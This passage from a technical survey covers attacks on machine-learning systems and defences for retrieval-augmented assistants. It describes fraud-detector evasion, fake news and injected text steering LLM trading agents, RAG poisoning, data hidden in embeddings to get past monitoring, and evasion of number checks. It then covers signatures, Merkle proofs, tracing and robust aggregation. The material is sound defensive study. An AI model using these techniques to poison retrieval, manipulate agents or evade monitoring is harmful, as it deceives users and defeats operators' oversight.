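The thief chooses the values in $x_c$, such as the amount, and knows but cannot change those in $x_k$, such as the card number. The thief cannot see the values in $x_u$, such as the card's past payments. Earlier published attacks relied on malicious software on the victim's device to reveal that history, and installing it is much harder than stealing a card. Lunghi and colleagues also cite evidence that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card, so the gradual method above may be uncommon.

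Their own attack uses a program that learns by trial and error. It chooses the values it controls, submits the payment, and adjusts its later choices according to whether the detector accepts it. Every trial is a real payment that may get the card blocked. The payments don't have to look natural to a person, however, because investigators see only the few that the software flags.

The researchers tried this on simulated payments against a random forest detector, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network detector, which passes the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments accepted over the first 300 and first 4,000 attempts.

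| Detector | Thief controls every feature | Card and terminal histories hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 15%, rising to 75% | 24%, rising to 28% |
| Neural network | 72%, rising to 89% | 80%, rising to 97% |

Hiding histories from the thief protected the random forest but not the neural network. The random forest had caught 82% of ordinary fraud and the neural network 81%, so a company that tested only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either. The random forest's advantage was smaller on real European card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, the attack reached 64% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. The dataset's features are anonymous, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the thief could control.

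Real thieves would probably do worse. Few have enough cards for 4,000 attempts, and banks update their detectors, whereas the detectors in the experiment stayed the same. On the other hand, the researchers did not tune their general-purpose setup for each detector.

### Which fields can the attacker change?

A model is harder to manipulate if it relies mainly on information that outsiders cannot alter. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this on public financial data. They made small changes to records to reverse a neural network's prediction, then counted the changed records that were also valid. A record whose card was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, for example, did not count.

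In a test on online payment data, an attack that kept card type and similar categorical fields valid produced an average of 93.7 successful records from a test set of about 12,000. The average fell to 4.3 when the researchers limited the attack to fields that a fraudster could plausibly control. Most of the useful information was in fields that only the company could change.

The result was very different for a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. An attack that ignored the rules of lending produced only 3.7 valid successes, because its monthly instalments rarely matched the loan's amount, interest rate and length. Recalculating the instalment after each change raised the number to 2,071. Limiting the attack to fields that borrowers report or choose themselves, such as income, loan amount and purpose, raised it again to 2,832.3, out of a test set of about 27,000,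 probably because this kept the attack from making other fields inconsistent with each other.

A lender that ran only the careless attack and discarded the invalid records would conclude that its model was safe. On the loan data, training the neural network on manipulated examples helped, but clipping extreme values before prediction, a simple form of input checking, did not. The attacks had full access to the model, and the researchers limited the size of each change statistically rather than by what it would cost a borrower.

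An attacker without that access could build a substitute model and hope that records that fool it also fool the real one. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) finds that card-fraud models are vulnerable to attacks transferred in this way. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that many thieves could obtain the labelled payment data needed to build a good substitute. They also say that research has not properly assessed the risk from fraudsters who adapt to a detector, so laboratory success rates do not show how often this happens to banks.

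### Traffic data

Navigation apps estimate traffic speed from the movement of phones on the road, so anyone with enough phones can contribute misleading data. In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 phones through Berlin while Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the nearly empty streets.

A simple average shows how this can work. If ten cars drive at 50 km/h and 99 phones move at 4 km/h, the average speed is about 8 km/h. Every phone reports its true position, but the average is misleading because it counts each phone as a separate vehicle. Google's calculation is presumably more elaborate. The video, which was an art project and not a controlled test, is evidence that the trick can work, but not that people commonly use it to redirect traffic.

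### False news and automated trading

Trading systems that read the news can react to a false report before a person has checked it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes and briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). The hackers did not need to break into any trading system.

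It is unclear how much of the fall automated trading caused. Reuters attributes the automated-trading explanation only to "some traders". Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that algorithms treated the tweet as true. But people were also reading the tweet, and one news-feed provider told the Press Herald that his service excluded Twitter because it was too noisy.

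In April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China moved markets without any known break-in. Euronews (2025) traced the earliest post it could find to an X account with about 800 followers. Larger accounts and some news organisations repeated the claim, and stocks swung by 8% in about half an hour, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) says the claim was apparently a misreading of a television interview, so the episode is better evidence of the markets' exposure to false news than of a deliberate attack.

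Researchers have studied attacks on trading models through prices and orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes how small changes to a market data stream could control a trading program, but the attacker must be able to alter the stream. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) uses a simulated order book (the list of offers to buy and sell) to show that a trader could mislead a model by trading, which requires only ordinary access to the market.

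Language models have since enabled trading programs to act on almost any text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent designed to buy, sell or hold a stock based on market data and news. They assumed an attacker who can only post publicly. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of tests on 15 US stocks, while text containing instructions to the agent did so in only 14%. Two short false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision every time.

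Signs of credibility mattered more than the claim itself. For some of the false reports, removing a named source or a "breaking" label reduced their success rate from 100% to zero. This seems to conflict with *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which finds that planted articles can shift a language model's forecasts without imitating a reputable outlet. But that study used whole news articles in several styles, which may influence a model in ways that a one-sentence report can't.

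A stronger model offered only partial protection. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests of the most effective attacks, compared with 65% for the small GPT-4o-mini. How the agents were arranged mattered more. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time when separate analyst agents reported to an aggregator before the trading decision, but 74% of the time when the analysts debated each other, because the debate created an apparent consensus around the false report.

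Wang and Saxena placed the false reports directly in the agent's input and did not test them alongside genuine news that contradicted them. Contradictory news could reduce the effect, as genuine documents could with planted ones. Their experiments were simulations, and they describe no attack on a deployed agent. In *TradeTrap* (2025), which also used simulated trading, one agent received coordinated fake news through its normal news channels, and its returns fell back towards the market benchmark. A second, more rule-bound agent kept stable returns even though the false stories influenced its decisions.

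An attacker can also control an agent's decision without making money from it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a single false report barely changed an account's value. Repeated false good news made the agent buy, and because prices rose over the two months, accounts that started with $10,000 ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the attack. Most of that average came from one stock. Repeated false bad news cost the accounts $309 on average. To profit, the attacker would need money and a brokerage account to trade ahead of the agents, and enough agents would have to read the same false report.

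## How can a system check that the data it reads is authentic and intact?

An operator can control what enters an index or a feature store and detect later changes to it, but cannot stop strangers from writing false forum posts or false news. Most of the methods for doing this come from older areas of computing, such as software distribution and payments. RAG researchers have paid them little attention. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers mainly about poisoning data before retrieval and only four mainly about defending that stage.

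### Checks at the entrance

The first step is access control. The appliance maker could give its policy team, its support staff and the forum software separate accounts, each able to write to only one collection, so that a forum post could never end up among the official policies. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used tools for storing embeddings. Five have their own logins and roles, and a sixth, pgvector, inherits them from the database it extends, so in most cases the company only has to configure them. However, someone who logs in with the right credentials may be dishonest or using another person's account, and access control does little for a source like the forum, which is open to everyone.

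Software can then check the form of each new item by comparing it with a schema, which lists the expected fields and their types, and by applying limits on range, size and repetition. These checks would have stopped the Cloudflare file. Similar checks on documents can reject unexpected file types, text in a colour that readers cannot see, and batches of nearly identical posts.

Comparing fields catches errors that limits on single fields miss. The travel speed that misled the fraud scorer after a change of units was within any sensible range. But a program that recalculated the speed from the times and places of the two payments would find the stored value too small by a factor of 3.6, because it was in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour.

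Data that passes these tests has the expected form but may still be wrong. For example, a false returns period of 14 days has the same form as the true period of 30 days.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the company stores $H(d)$ when it approves a document $d$, it can later check whether the copy it is about to use is identical to $d$ by hashing the copy and comparing the result with $H(d)$.

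This works only if the stored hash is safe. An intruder who can rewrite both the document and its hash will leave a matching pair. A digital signature prevents this by adding a secret. The policy team keeps a private key $sk$, gives out a public key $pk$, and computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(d)\,\Vert\,\text{source}\,\Vert\,\text{version}\,\Vert\,\text{expiry date}\big)$$

where $\Vert$ joins the items into one string. Anyone with $pk$ can check $\sigma$, but only someone with $sk$ can produce it. An intruder in the database could still delete the returns policy, but could not alter it and give it a valid signature.

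A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this text and these labels, but not that the text is true. A dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key can sign a false policy. The colleague who uploaded a draft returns policy by mistake would probably have signed it too.

### A document that changes after approval

Suppose the support assistant also uses a supplier's web page about descaling kettles. On Monday an employee reads the page, which says to mix one part descaler with 20 parts water, and approves it. The indexing program stores a copy and its hash. On Wednesday an intruder on the supplier's website changes the 20 to a 2. That night the program does its nightly fetch of the page and finds that the page's hash no longer matches the stored one. It keeps Monday's copy in use and sends the new one to the employee, so customers never see the dangerous ratio.

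Without the comparison, Monday's approval would have been worthless, because the assistant would have used a different text from the one the employee read. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could make this kind of switch. The researchers examined training datasets of images that are distributed as lists of web addresses, so each user downloads whatever the addresses hold at the time. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them. They estimated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. A developer may download training data only once, but a retrieval system that fetches pages every night gives an attacker a new opportunity each time.

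One proposal is to distribute a hash of the content with each address, but harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also break the match. A harmless edit to the descaling page would likewise change its hash.

| What happened to the supplier's page | Do the hashes match? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Keep the copy |
| The website updated the year in the footer | No | Accept the new page |
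| The supplier corrected its advice after an accident | No | Accept the new page at once |
| An intruder changed the mixing ratio | No | Keep the old copy |
| The advice became outdated, but nobody edited the page | Yes | Find newer advice |

A program that always keeps the old copy after a mismatch would block the intruder's change, but also the safety correction, so a person has to decide whether to accept each change. If the company uses 2,000 such pages and 5% of them change on a typical night, its staff must review 100 pages a day and may start approving changes without reading them.

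The company can reduce this work by hashing only the main text and showing reviewers only the lines that changed. The program must then index exactly the text it hashed, or an attacker could hide an instruction in the unchecked footer. Signatures from the supplier would also help if the supplier keeps its signing key off the web server, but the company cannot make every supplier sign its pages.

Another option is to wait before accepting an edit. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, so that volunteers remove the edit too late. A delay gives the volunteers time to act, but on the kettle page it would also hold back the correction after the accident.

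### Old data presented as new

An attacker who cannot forge a policy might resubmit a genuine, signed one from three years ago, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the indexing program can accept a document only if its signed version number is higher than that of the last accepted version. An attacker might also block new versions so that the old policy stays in use. The program can detect this from the expiry date, because a replacement should have arrived by then.

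Events need similar protection. Suppose someone copies a genuine, signed record of a €20 payment and sends it to the fraud scorer's event stream another 30 times. Each copy has a valid signature, but the card's payment count and average are now wrong. If every event has a signed identifier $i$ and time $t$, the feature pipeline can accept it only if

$$0 \le t_{\text{now}} - t \le \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad i \notin S$$

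where $S$ is the set of identifiers accepted during the last $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ set to five minutes, the pipeline only has to remember five minutes of identifiers. But it will also reject a real payment that a shop's terminal reports ten minutes late because it lost its connection. A larger $\Delta$ lets such payments in at the cost of a longer memory.

The test stops repeated and very late events, but not new false ones. The sender supplies the time, so a dishonest merchant can put a current timestamp on an invented payment.

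### Proof for each passage

The retriever returns passages, and nobody can check a signature on a whole manual against one paragraph of it. The company could sign every passage separately. It could also build a Merkle tree, which lets one signature cover them all. A program hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs until a single number, the root, remains. For four passages $p_1$ to $p_4$ with hashes $h_i = H(p_i)$, the root is

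$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \Vert h_2)\,\Vert\,H(h_3 \Vert h_4)\big)$$

To check $p_3$, a program needs the passage itself, $h_4$, $H(h_1 \Vert h_2)$ and the signed root. It recomputes the root from the first three and compares the result with the signed root. In a knowledge base of a million passages, each check needs about 20 extra hashes.

Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol Shukla and Joshi presented in 2025, uses this structure. According to *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), the protocol attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved passage. The system includes a claim in its answer only if all the supporting passages pass the check, and otherwise it abstains. Tampering therefore leaves the user without an answer instead of producing a false one, though that might be enough for an attacker who wants to silence the assistant. The protocol relies on a single signer and a fixed snapshot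 of the documents, so one stolen key defeats it and every update requires a new root.

In Mindstone's talk *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the speaker hopes the method will stop 58% to 60% of attacks but presents no experiment to support that figure. The speaker also says the method detects only tampering that happens after the company has committed to its documents. This is a large limitation, because most of the poisoning attacks described earlier add a new text that the company itself then indexes, so a false forum post would receive a valid proof.

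An answer can also misquote an authentic passage. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a different protocol with a similar name, addresses this problem for numbers. It marks a number in an answer as verified only if it matches an entry in a set of structured claims, and marks all others as unverified. A verified number can still be wrong if the entry it matches is wrong.

Sometimes the user distrusts the company that runs the search. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lets the company prove that it retrieved passages honestly without revealing the rest of its collection. Liu and colleagues report that for a 37 GB dataset the proof took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to check, which might suit an audit but is too slow for a chat.

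Liu and colleagues' own system adds human judgment by having a committee of experts score each document before the system uses it. Cryptography hides the individual votes and prevents anyone from altering the total. The researchers state that a high score means the committee endorsed the document, not that the document is true. Their tests measured speed (tallying 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds) but not whether experts would keep false documents out.

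### When an insider signs a false number

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers a government employee who changes one figure in an official document, for example by raising the US standard tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. RAGShield's first layer, adapted from software supply chain security, rejects any document without a valid signature. This layer alone does not stop the employee, who has a valid signing key.

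Comparing embeddings doesn't reveal the change either. Patil tested 174 pairs of passages that differed only in a number. Raising one deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The paper explains this with a formula. If an embedding is the average of vectors for a passage's $n$ tokens, and the edit changes $t$ of those vectors by at most $B$ each, then

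$$\lVert E(p') - E(p)\rVert \le \frac{t}{n}\,B$$

When two tokens out of 200 change, the embedding moves by at most 1% of $B$, however many dollars are involved. Patil calls this a proof, but it omits the effect of a new number on the other tokens' vectors. In the transformer models that produce such embeddings, each token's vector depends on the tokens around it. The measurements still support the conclusion for the two models Patil tried. The *TriShieldRAG* paper, which describes another defence, acknowledges that its own relevance check misses such changes and suggests adding a check like Patil's.

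A hash comparison would catch the edit if the employee altered a stored document without the approver's knowledge, because changing a single digit changes the hash, but it would not catch it if the employee is the approver. RAGShield therefore checks the figures themselves. It extracts each amount by pattern matching, identifies what the amount refers to, and looks for the same item elsewhere in the collection. If three other sources give the deduction as $15,000, the system treats $15,500 as suspicious and blocks the passage. It also uses a calendar of when agencies normally announce new rates to flag changes at other times.

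Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five US tax publications, with 430 altered figures. RAGShield caught all 430, and a comparison of embeddings caught 79. However, Patil altered only items that appeared in at least two passages, and took the correct values from the same collection. Of the 199 distinct items RAGShield had recorded, 86 appeared in two or more passages. The other 113 had no second passage to contradict a false figure. The appliance maker would have the same problem with refurbished blenders, whose returns period appears in only one document.

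Attackers who knew how RAGShield worked did better. In a separate test of seven evasion methods, RAGShield caught 69% of attempts. The attempts it missed all used figures written in a form that the pattern matching didn't recognize, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". Patil argues that such forms also make the language model less likely to repeat the figure. This seems doubtful for numbers written as words, which a capable model can read easily.

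RAGShield flagged none of the 100 passages in the false-alarm test, but these were general-knowledge passages without any government figures. A genuine change in rates is harder to handle because it contradicts every older document in the collection. Checking whether the change comes at the usual time of year helps, but an insider can pass that check by waiting for the right season. For a small set of important figures, such as returns periods and refund limits, the appliance maker could require two people to approve every change, so that an insider would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

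### Signing the embeddings

Integrity checks need to cover embeddings as well as text, because the retriever compares embeddings. An intruder could replace a forum post's embedding with that of the returns policy without changing any text. The post would then rank high for questions about returns, and a hash of its text would still match.

Wanger studied how an attacker could smuggle data out by altering embeddings. The attacker is an engineer who can write to the index and read its backups but cannot copy confidential documents without the company's monitoring software detecting it. The engineer hides data in the embeddings and later recovers it from a backup. Monitoring software scans documents and network traffic but does not check lists of numbers for hidden messages.

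An attacker can hide data in an embedding by treating two of its numbers as a point on a plane and rotating that point slightly around the origin. Rotating the embedding (0.6, 0.8) by 0.1 radians, for example, gives roughly (0.52, 0.86), which still has length 1. The choice of pairs and angles encodes the data. Embeddings from the OpenAI model that Wanger used have 3,072 numbers, so a few small rotations hardly change an embedding's direction, and searches still find the right passages.

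Wanger tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could separate altered embeddings from clean ones. A score of 0.5 means a detector does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Change to the embedding | Similarity to the original | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 0.1 radians | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak random noise | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
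| Stronger random noise | 0.874 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| The same shift added to every embedding | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures come from only 68 passages, 27 to train the detectors and 41 to test them. Small rotations also went undetected in two other collections totaling more than 26,000 passages.

The more data an attacker hides in each embedding, the easier it is to detect. The better detector scored about 0.92 with 256 bytes hidden per embedding and at least 0.99 with 512 bytes. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives a theoretical ceiling of about 1,920 bytes per embedding, far above the amounts the detectors caught. But it also reports that attackers with full knowledge of the detectors could avoid them entirely.

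Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, uses signatures instead of a detector. The program that creates an embedding signs a hash of it together with a hash of the source text and the name of the embedding model. Any later change to the embedding makes the signature invalid. The checking program can also tell an altered embedding from one attached to the wrong text or made by the wrong model, so it would catch the forum post with the policy's embedding. Wanger presents this as a consequence of the design, not as a test result.

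VectorPin fails if the attacker has the private key or gets a malicious embedding signed at the start. This is a serious limit here because Wanger's engineer can write to the software that fills the index. The company would have to run the signing program, and ideally the embedding model too, where that engineer cannot change them. Vector databases also often compress embeddings to save space, and a signature on the original will not match the less precise copy, so the company must keep the originals or sign the compressed copies. None of the seven products in Wanger's survey checks the integrity of embeddings by default.

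### Tracing a bad answer and cleaning up

If a false text gets past all of these checks, the operator must find it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a method that starts from a user's complaint. It takes the question and the wrong answer, retrieves the top $k$ passages, and asks a language model whether each one leads to that answer. It sets aside the passages the model flags and retrieves again from the rest, until it has $k$ passages that the model does not flag.

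Suppose $k$ is 5 and the first search returns three planted passages and two clean ones. With the three removed, the second search returns the two clean passages and three new ones, one of them planted. With that one removed, the third search returns the four clean passages and a fifth clean one, and the process stops after examining nine passages instead of the whole knowledge base. Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked against three poisoning attacks on three datasets and withstood two attacks designed to evade it.

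The method depends on complaints, and a customer who believes the false returns period will not report it. Complaints can also be malicious. If someone reports a correct answer as wrong, the model may flag the true passages behind it, because the prompt tells it to ignore its background knowledge when it judges a passage. An employee should therefore confirm that the answer was wrong before anyone deletes anything.

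RAGForensics also removes only the passages that affect the reported question, and a prankster who planted one post probably planted others. *RAGtrap*, by Kapelinski and Kreutz, describes a system that records a signed provenance entry for every passage when it enters the system, indexed by source and content hash. Once the company knows which forum account posted the false text, it can look up everything else from that account and delete it without removing unrelated posts.

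Copies and derived texts remain after the deletion. Suppose a program included the false post in a weekly summary of customer tips, and the assistant used that summary in three answers now in its cache. Deleting the post leaves all four in place, and a search for the post's wording may miss them because they paraphrase it. If each derived text has a list of its sources, a program can trace the post to the summary and then to the answers, delete the answers, and rewrite the summary from the remaining posts. Without such lists, the company would have to clear the whole cache and rebuild every summary written since the post arrived. The same applies to entries in an assistant's memory and to features, which the pipeline must recalculate from the event log without the false events.

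Versioned snapshots, which are dated, uneditable copies of the documents and the index, help engineers trace problems and repair them. If the system logs the snapshot number with each answer, an engineer can rerun an old question with the data the assistant had at the time. During an incident, restoring an earlier snapshot may be faster than searching for individual passages.

But a snapshot copies whatever the system contained that day, which may include the attack. If the prankster posted on 3 May and the first complaint came on 20 May, every snapshot taken between those dates contains the false post. Restoring the 2 May snapshot removes the post, along with 18 days of genuine updates. It also brings back documents the company has since deliberately deleted and the older, looser access lists, so the company must reapply its deletions and restrictions before customers use the restored index.

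## Can a system answer correctly when some retrieved passages are false?

Some false texts will get past the checks on a knowledge base and stay there until someone complains. If a support assistant retrieves ten passages about returns and one is a prankster's false post, the other nine may still be enough for a correct answer. Researchers have tried removing false passages before the model reads them, and combining the passages so that no single one has much influence on the answer.

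### Why filters miss well-written lies

A filter looks for passages that differ from normal ones. A common measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage's perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated words and symbols might score in the thousands, so a filter with a limit of 500 would remove it. Such a filter can catch attacks that optimise a text for the retriever until it turns into gibberish.

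Other filters use clustering to find an unusually tight group among the retrieved passages, because five planted passages that all support the same false answer are likely to have similar embeddings. A third kind examines the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the passages. Xu and colleagues list one such defence, RevPRAG, and another that examines how the model distributes its attention over the passages. Methods like these need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

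All of these methods have trouble with fluent text. A language model can write a planted passage that is no more surprising than a genuine one. Searching for groups of similar passages misses an attacker who plants only one text, and it can flag three genuine copies of the returns policy. A CorruptRAG text, which presents the correct answer as outdated, reads like a real policy update. Xu and colleagues call this a "signal mismatch", because attacks increasingly produce text that fits the collection while many defences still rely on detecting abnormal text. They recommend relying more on provenance, on patterns across many questions, and on how much each passage changes the answer.

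Measurements support this criticism, at least for simple filters. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, the filter reduced attack success from 62% to 60%. A filter on the size of each embedding reduced it to 61%. Even against the white-box version, which swaps words so that the retriever ranks its passages higher, the perplexity filter only reduced success from 64% to 63%.

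A stricter limit would catch more planted texts but would also remove genuine passages with unusual wording, such as a list of part numbers in a repair manual.

### RobustRAG: one answer per passage

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a single false passage can affect how the model treats the others, for example by including a claim that they are outdated or an instruction to ignore them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that prevents this by dividing the passages into groups, by default with one passage each, and having the model answer the question separately from each group. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

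The answers are hard to combine because a program that compares them letter by letter would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. RobustRAG's keyword method therefore extracts the important words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold, then asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords, without any passages. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a planted passage can't inflate a word's count by repeating it.

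Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and the system retrieves ten good passages. "Everest" appears in eight of the ten answers, "Nepal" in four and "K2" in two. With a fixed threshold of 3, the model receives "Everest" and "Nepal" and writes its final answer from them.

If an attacker injects one passage, it pushes one good passage out of the top ten. Losing the good passage's answer lowers a keyword's count by at most one, and adding the false answer raises it by at most one, so no count changes by more than one.

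| Keyword | Count without attack | Possible counts under attack | Does it reach 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 8 | 7 to 9 | Always |
| Nepal | 4 | 3 to 5 | Always |
| K2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | Sometimes |
| A new word, such as Fuji | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never |

The attacker could write infinitely many passages, but only two keyword lists can reach the model, one with "K2" and one without, so a tester can try both. If the model answers "Everest" both times, no single planted passage can make the system answer this question wrongly. If the list with "K2" leads the model to a wrong answer, there is no such guarantee.

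RobustRAG's actual threshold for short answers is a fifth of the number of passages that yield an answer, up to a maximum of 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so the same two lists remain possible in this example. But if only four good passages and the planted one yield answers, the threshold falls to 1 and the attacker's word gets onto the list. The protection is therefore weakest on subjects that few documents cover.

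### What certified accuracy means

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, which shows only how it copes with the attacks they tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that a system provably answers correctly whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of retrieved passages. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, let $M$ be 1 if the system's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The certified score for the question is

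$$\tau(q) = \min_{P'} M\big(\text{answer}(q, P'),\, a\big)$$

where $P'$ ranges over every set of passages the attacker could bring about. Certified accuracy is the average of $\tau$ over all test questions. The attacker may know the defence, the model and the question, and may place the planted passages at any rank.

In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question through Google Search and let the attacker control one. On 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, the small model Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, the keyword method answered 61% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 26%.

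Actual attacks did much less damage than the certified figure allows for. Under a PoisonedRAG attack on RealtimeQA, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B still answered 72% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. Without the defence, the figures were 16% and 80%. The system's accuracy against the best possible attack must lie between the certified 38% and the observed 72%. The gap exists partly because the certificate counts a question as lost whenever any possible keyword list leads to a wrong answer, even if no known attack produces that list.

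Certification works better when the possible answers are fixed in advance. In a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, each passage's answer counts as one vote, and one planted passage cannot change the result if the winning answer leads by more than one vote among the other passages. Certified accuracy on this version was 69% to 71%, depending on the model.

Long answers are harder, because a list of keywords loses much of a paragraph's content. For these, Xiang and colleagues developed a second method that combines the passages while the model is writing. For each next token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately, and the program adds them up. Suppose the probabilities from nine good passages add up to 6.8 for "Everest" and 0.9 for "K2". A probability cannot exceed 1, so one planted passage can raise "K2" to at most 1.9, which is still well below the total for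 "Everest". When the totals are close, the program can use the token that the model would have chosen without any documents, which the attacker cannot influence. Unlike the keyword method, which works with any model that returns text, this method needs access to the model's probabilities.

Even so, RobustRAG made long answers worse. On a test of writing short biographies, Mistral-7B scored 78 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, 63 to 71 with the different versions of RobustRAG, and 59 with no retrieval.

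### When good passages are in the minority

RobustRAG can work only if useful passages outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. Certified accuracy fell as the attacker controlled more passages, and reached zero at five of the ten retrieved.

They consider one planted passage in ten realistic for web search, because an attacker would struggle to get many pages into the top results. The assumption is less realistic for the appliance maker's index. A prankster with several forum accounts can post the same lie ten times, and only one genuine document gives the returns period for refurbished blenders. If two false posts are retrieved alongside that document, no way of combining the passages can recover the correct period, and the best the assistant can do is decline to answer.

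Answering from each document separately also makes it hard to combine facts from different documents. Suppose one document says that refurbished goods follow the outlet's rules, and another says that the outlet accepts returns for 14 days. A model that reads only one of them cannot work out the returns period for a refurbished blender. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones.

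RobustRAG needs moderately more computation than ordinary RAG, taking 1.16 to 3.65 times as long in tests. It called the model ten times, but each call read only one passage, so the slowdown was less than tenfold.

A company also can't use the certificate to decide whether to trust a particular answer to a customer, because calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The certificate is instead a way to compare systems before deployment.

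### Looking for the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses the answers only to decide which passages to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those passages to the language model together, so the model can still connect facts from different documents.

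If two sets are equally large, the program keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages. The first two say that customers have 30 days to return a blender, the next two say 14 days, and the fifth says only that customers need a receipt. The largest consistent sets are passages 1, 2 and 5 and passages 3, 4 and 5. The program keeps the first set, so the assistant answers 30 days.

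This rule assumes that higher-ranked passages tend to be more reliable. Shen and colleagues designed the method mainly for web search, where companies have spent more than two decades making it hard for manipulated pages to reach the top. In a company's own index, rank usually measures only similarity to the question. PoisonedRAG's texts score high on similarity, so the two false passages in the example might well rank first, and the rule would then choose them.

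Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted passages if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved passages, there are enough passages, and the model comparing answers makes few mistakes. With 20 passages, four of them planted, the proof requires the model to report a false contradiction between two good answers less than about 3% of the time. The model they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test of ordinary sentence pairs and 70% accurate on a test designed to be difficult. Short answers to the same question may be easier to compare than those sentences, but the test results don't show that the model meets the 3% requirement. If the model never made a mistake, the method would find exactly the good passages whenever they were in the majority.

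The method calls the language model once per passage, compares every pair of the resulting answers, and calls the model once more for the final answer. Ten passages require 45 comparisons, and 20 require 190. Finding the largest consistent set exactly is practical for up to about 20 passages. For larger numbers, Shen and colleagues take repeated samples that favour more reliable documents and combine the results, which preserves some of the guarantees. They report better resistance to attacks than earlier methods and high accuracy without an attack, including on long answers.

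### PRA-RAG: a faster method with a weaker promise

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works with embeddings instead of separate answers. It retrieves somewhat more passages than it needs, for example eight, and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a point by joining the embeddings of its passages. It then finds the smallest ball centred on each point that contains more than half of all the points, and selects the group whose ball is smallest. The model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

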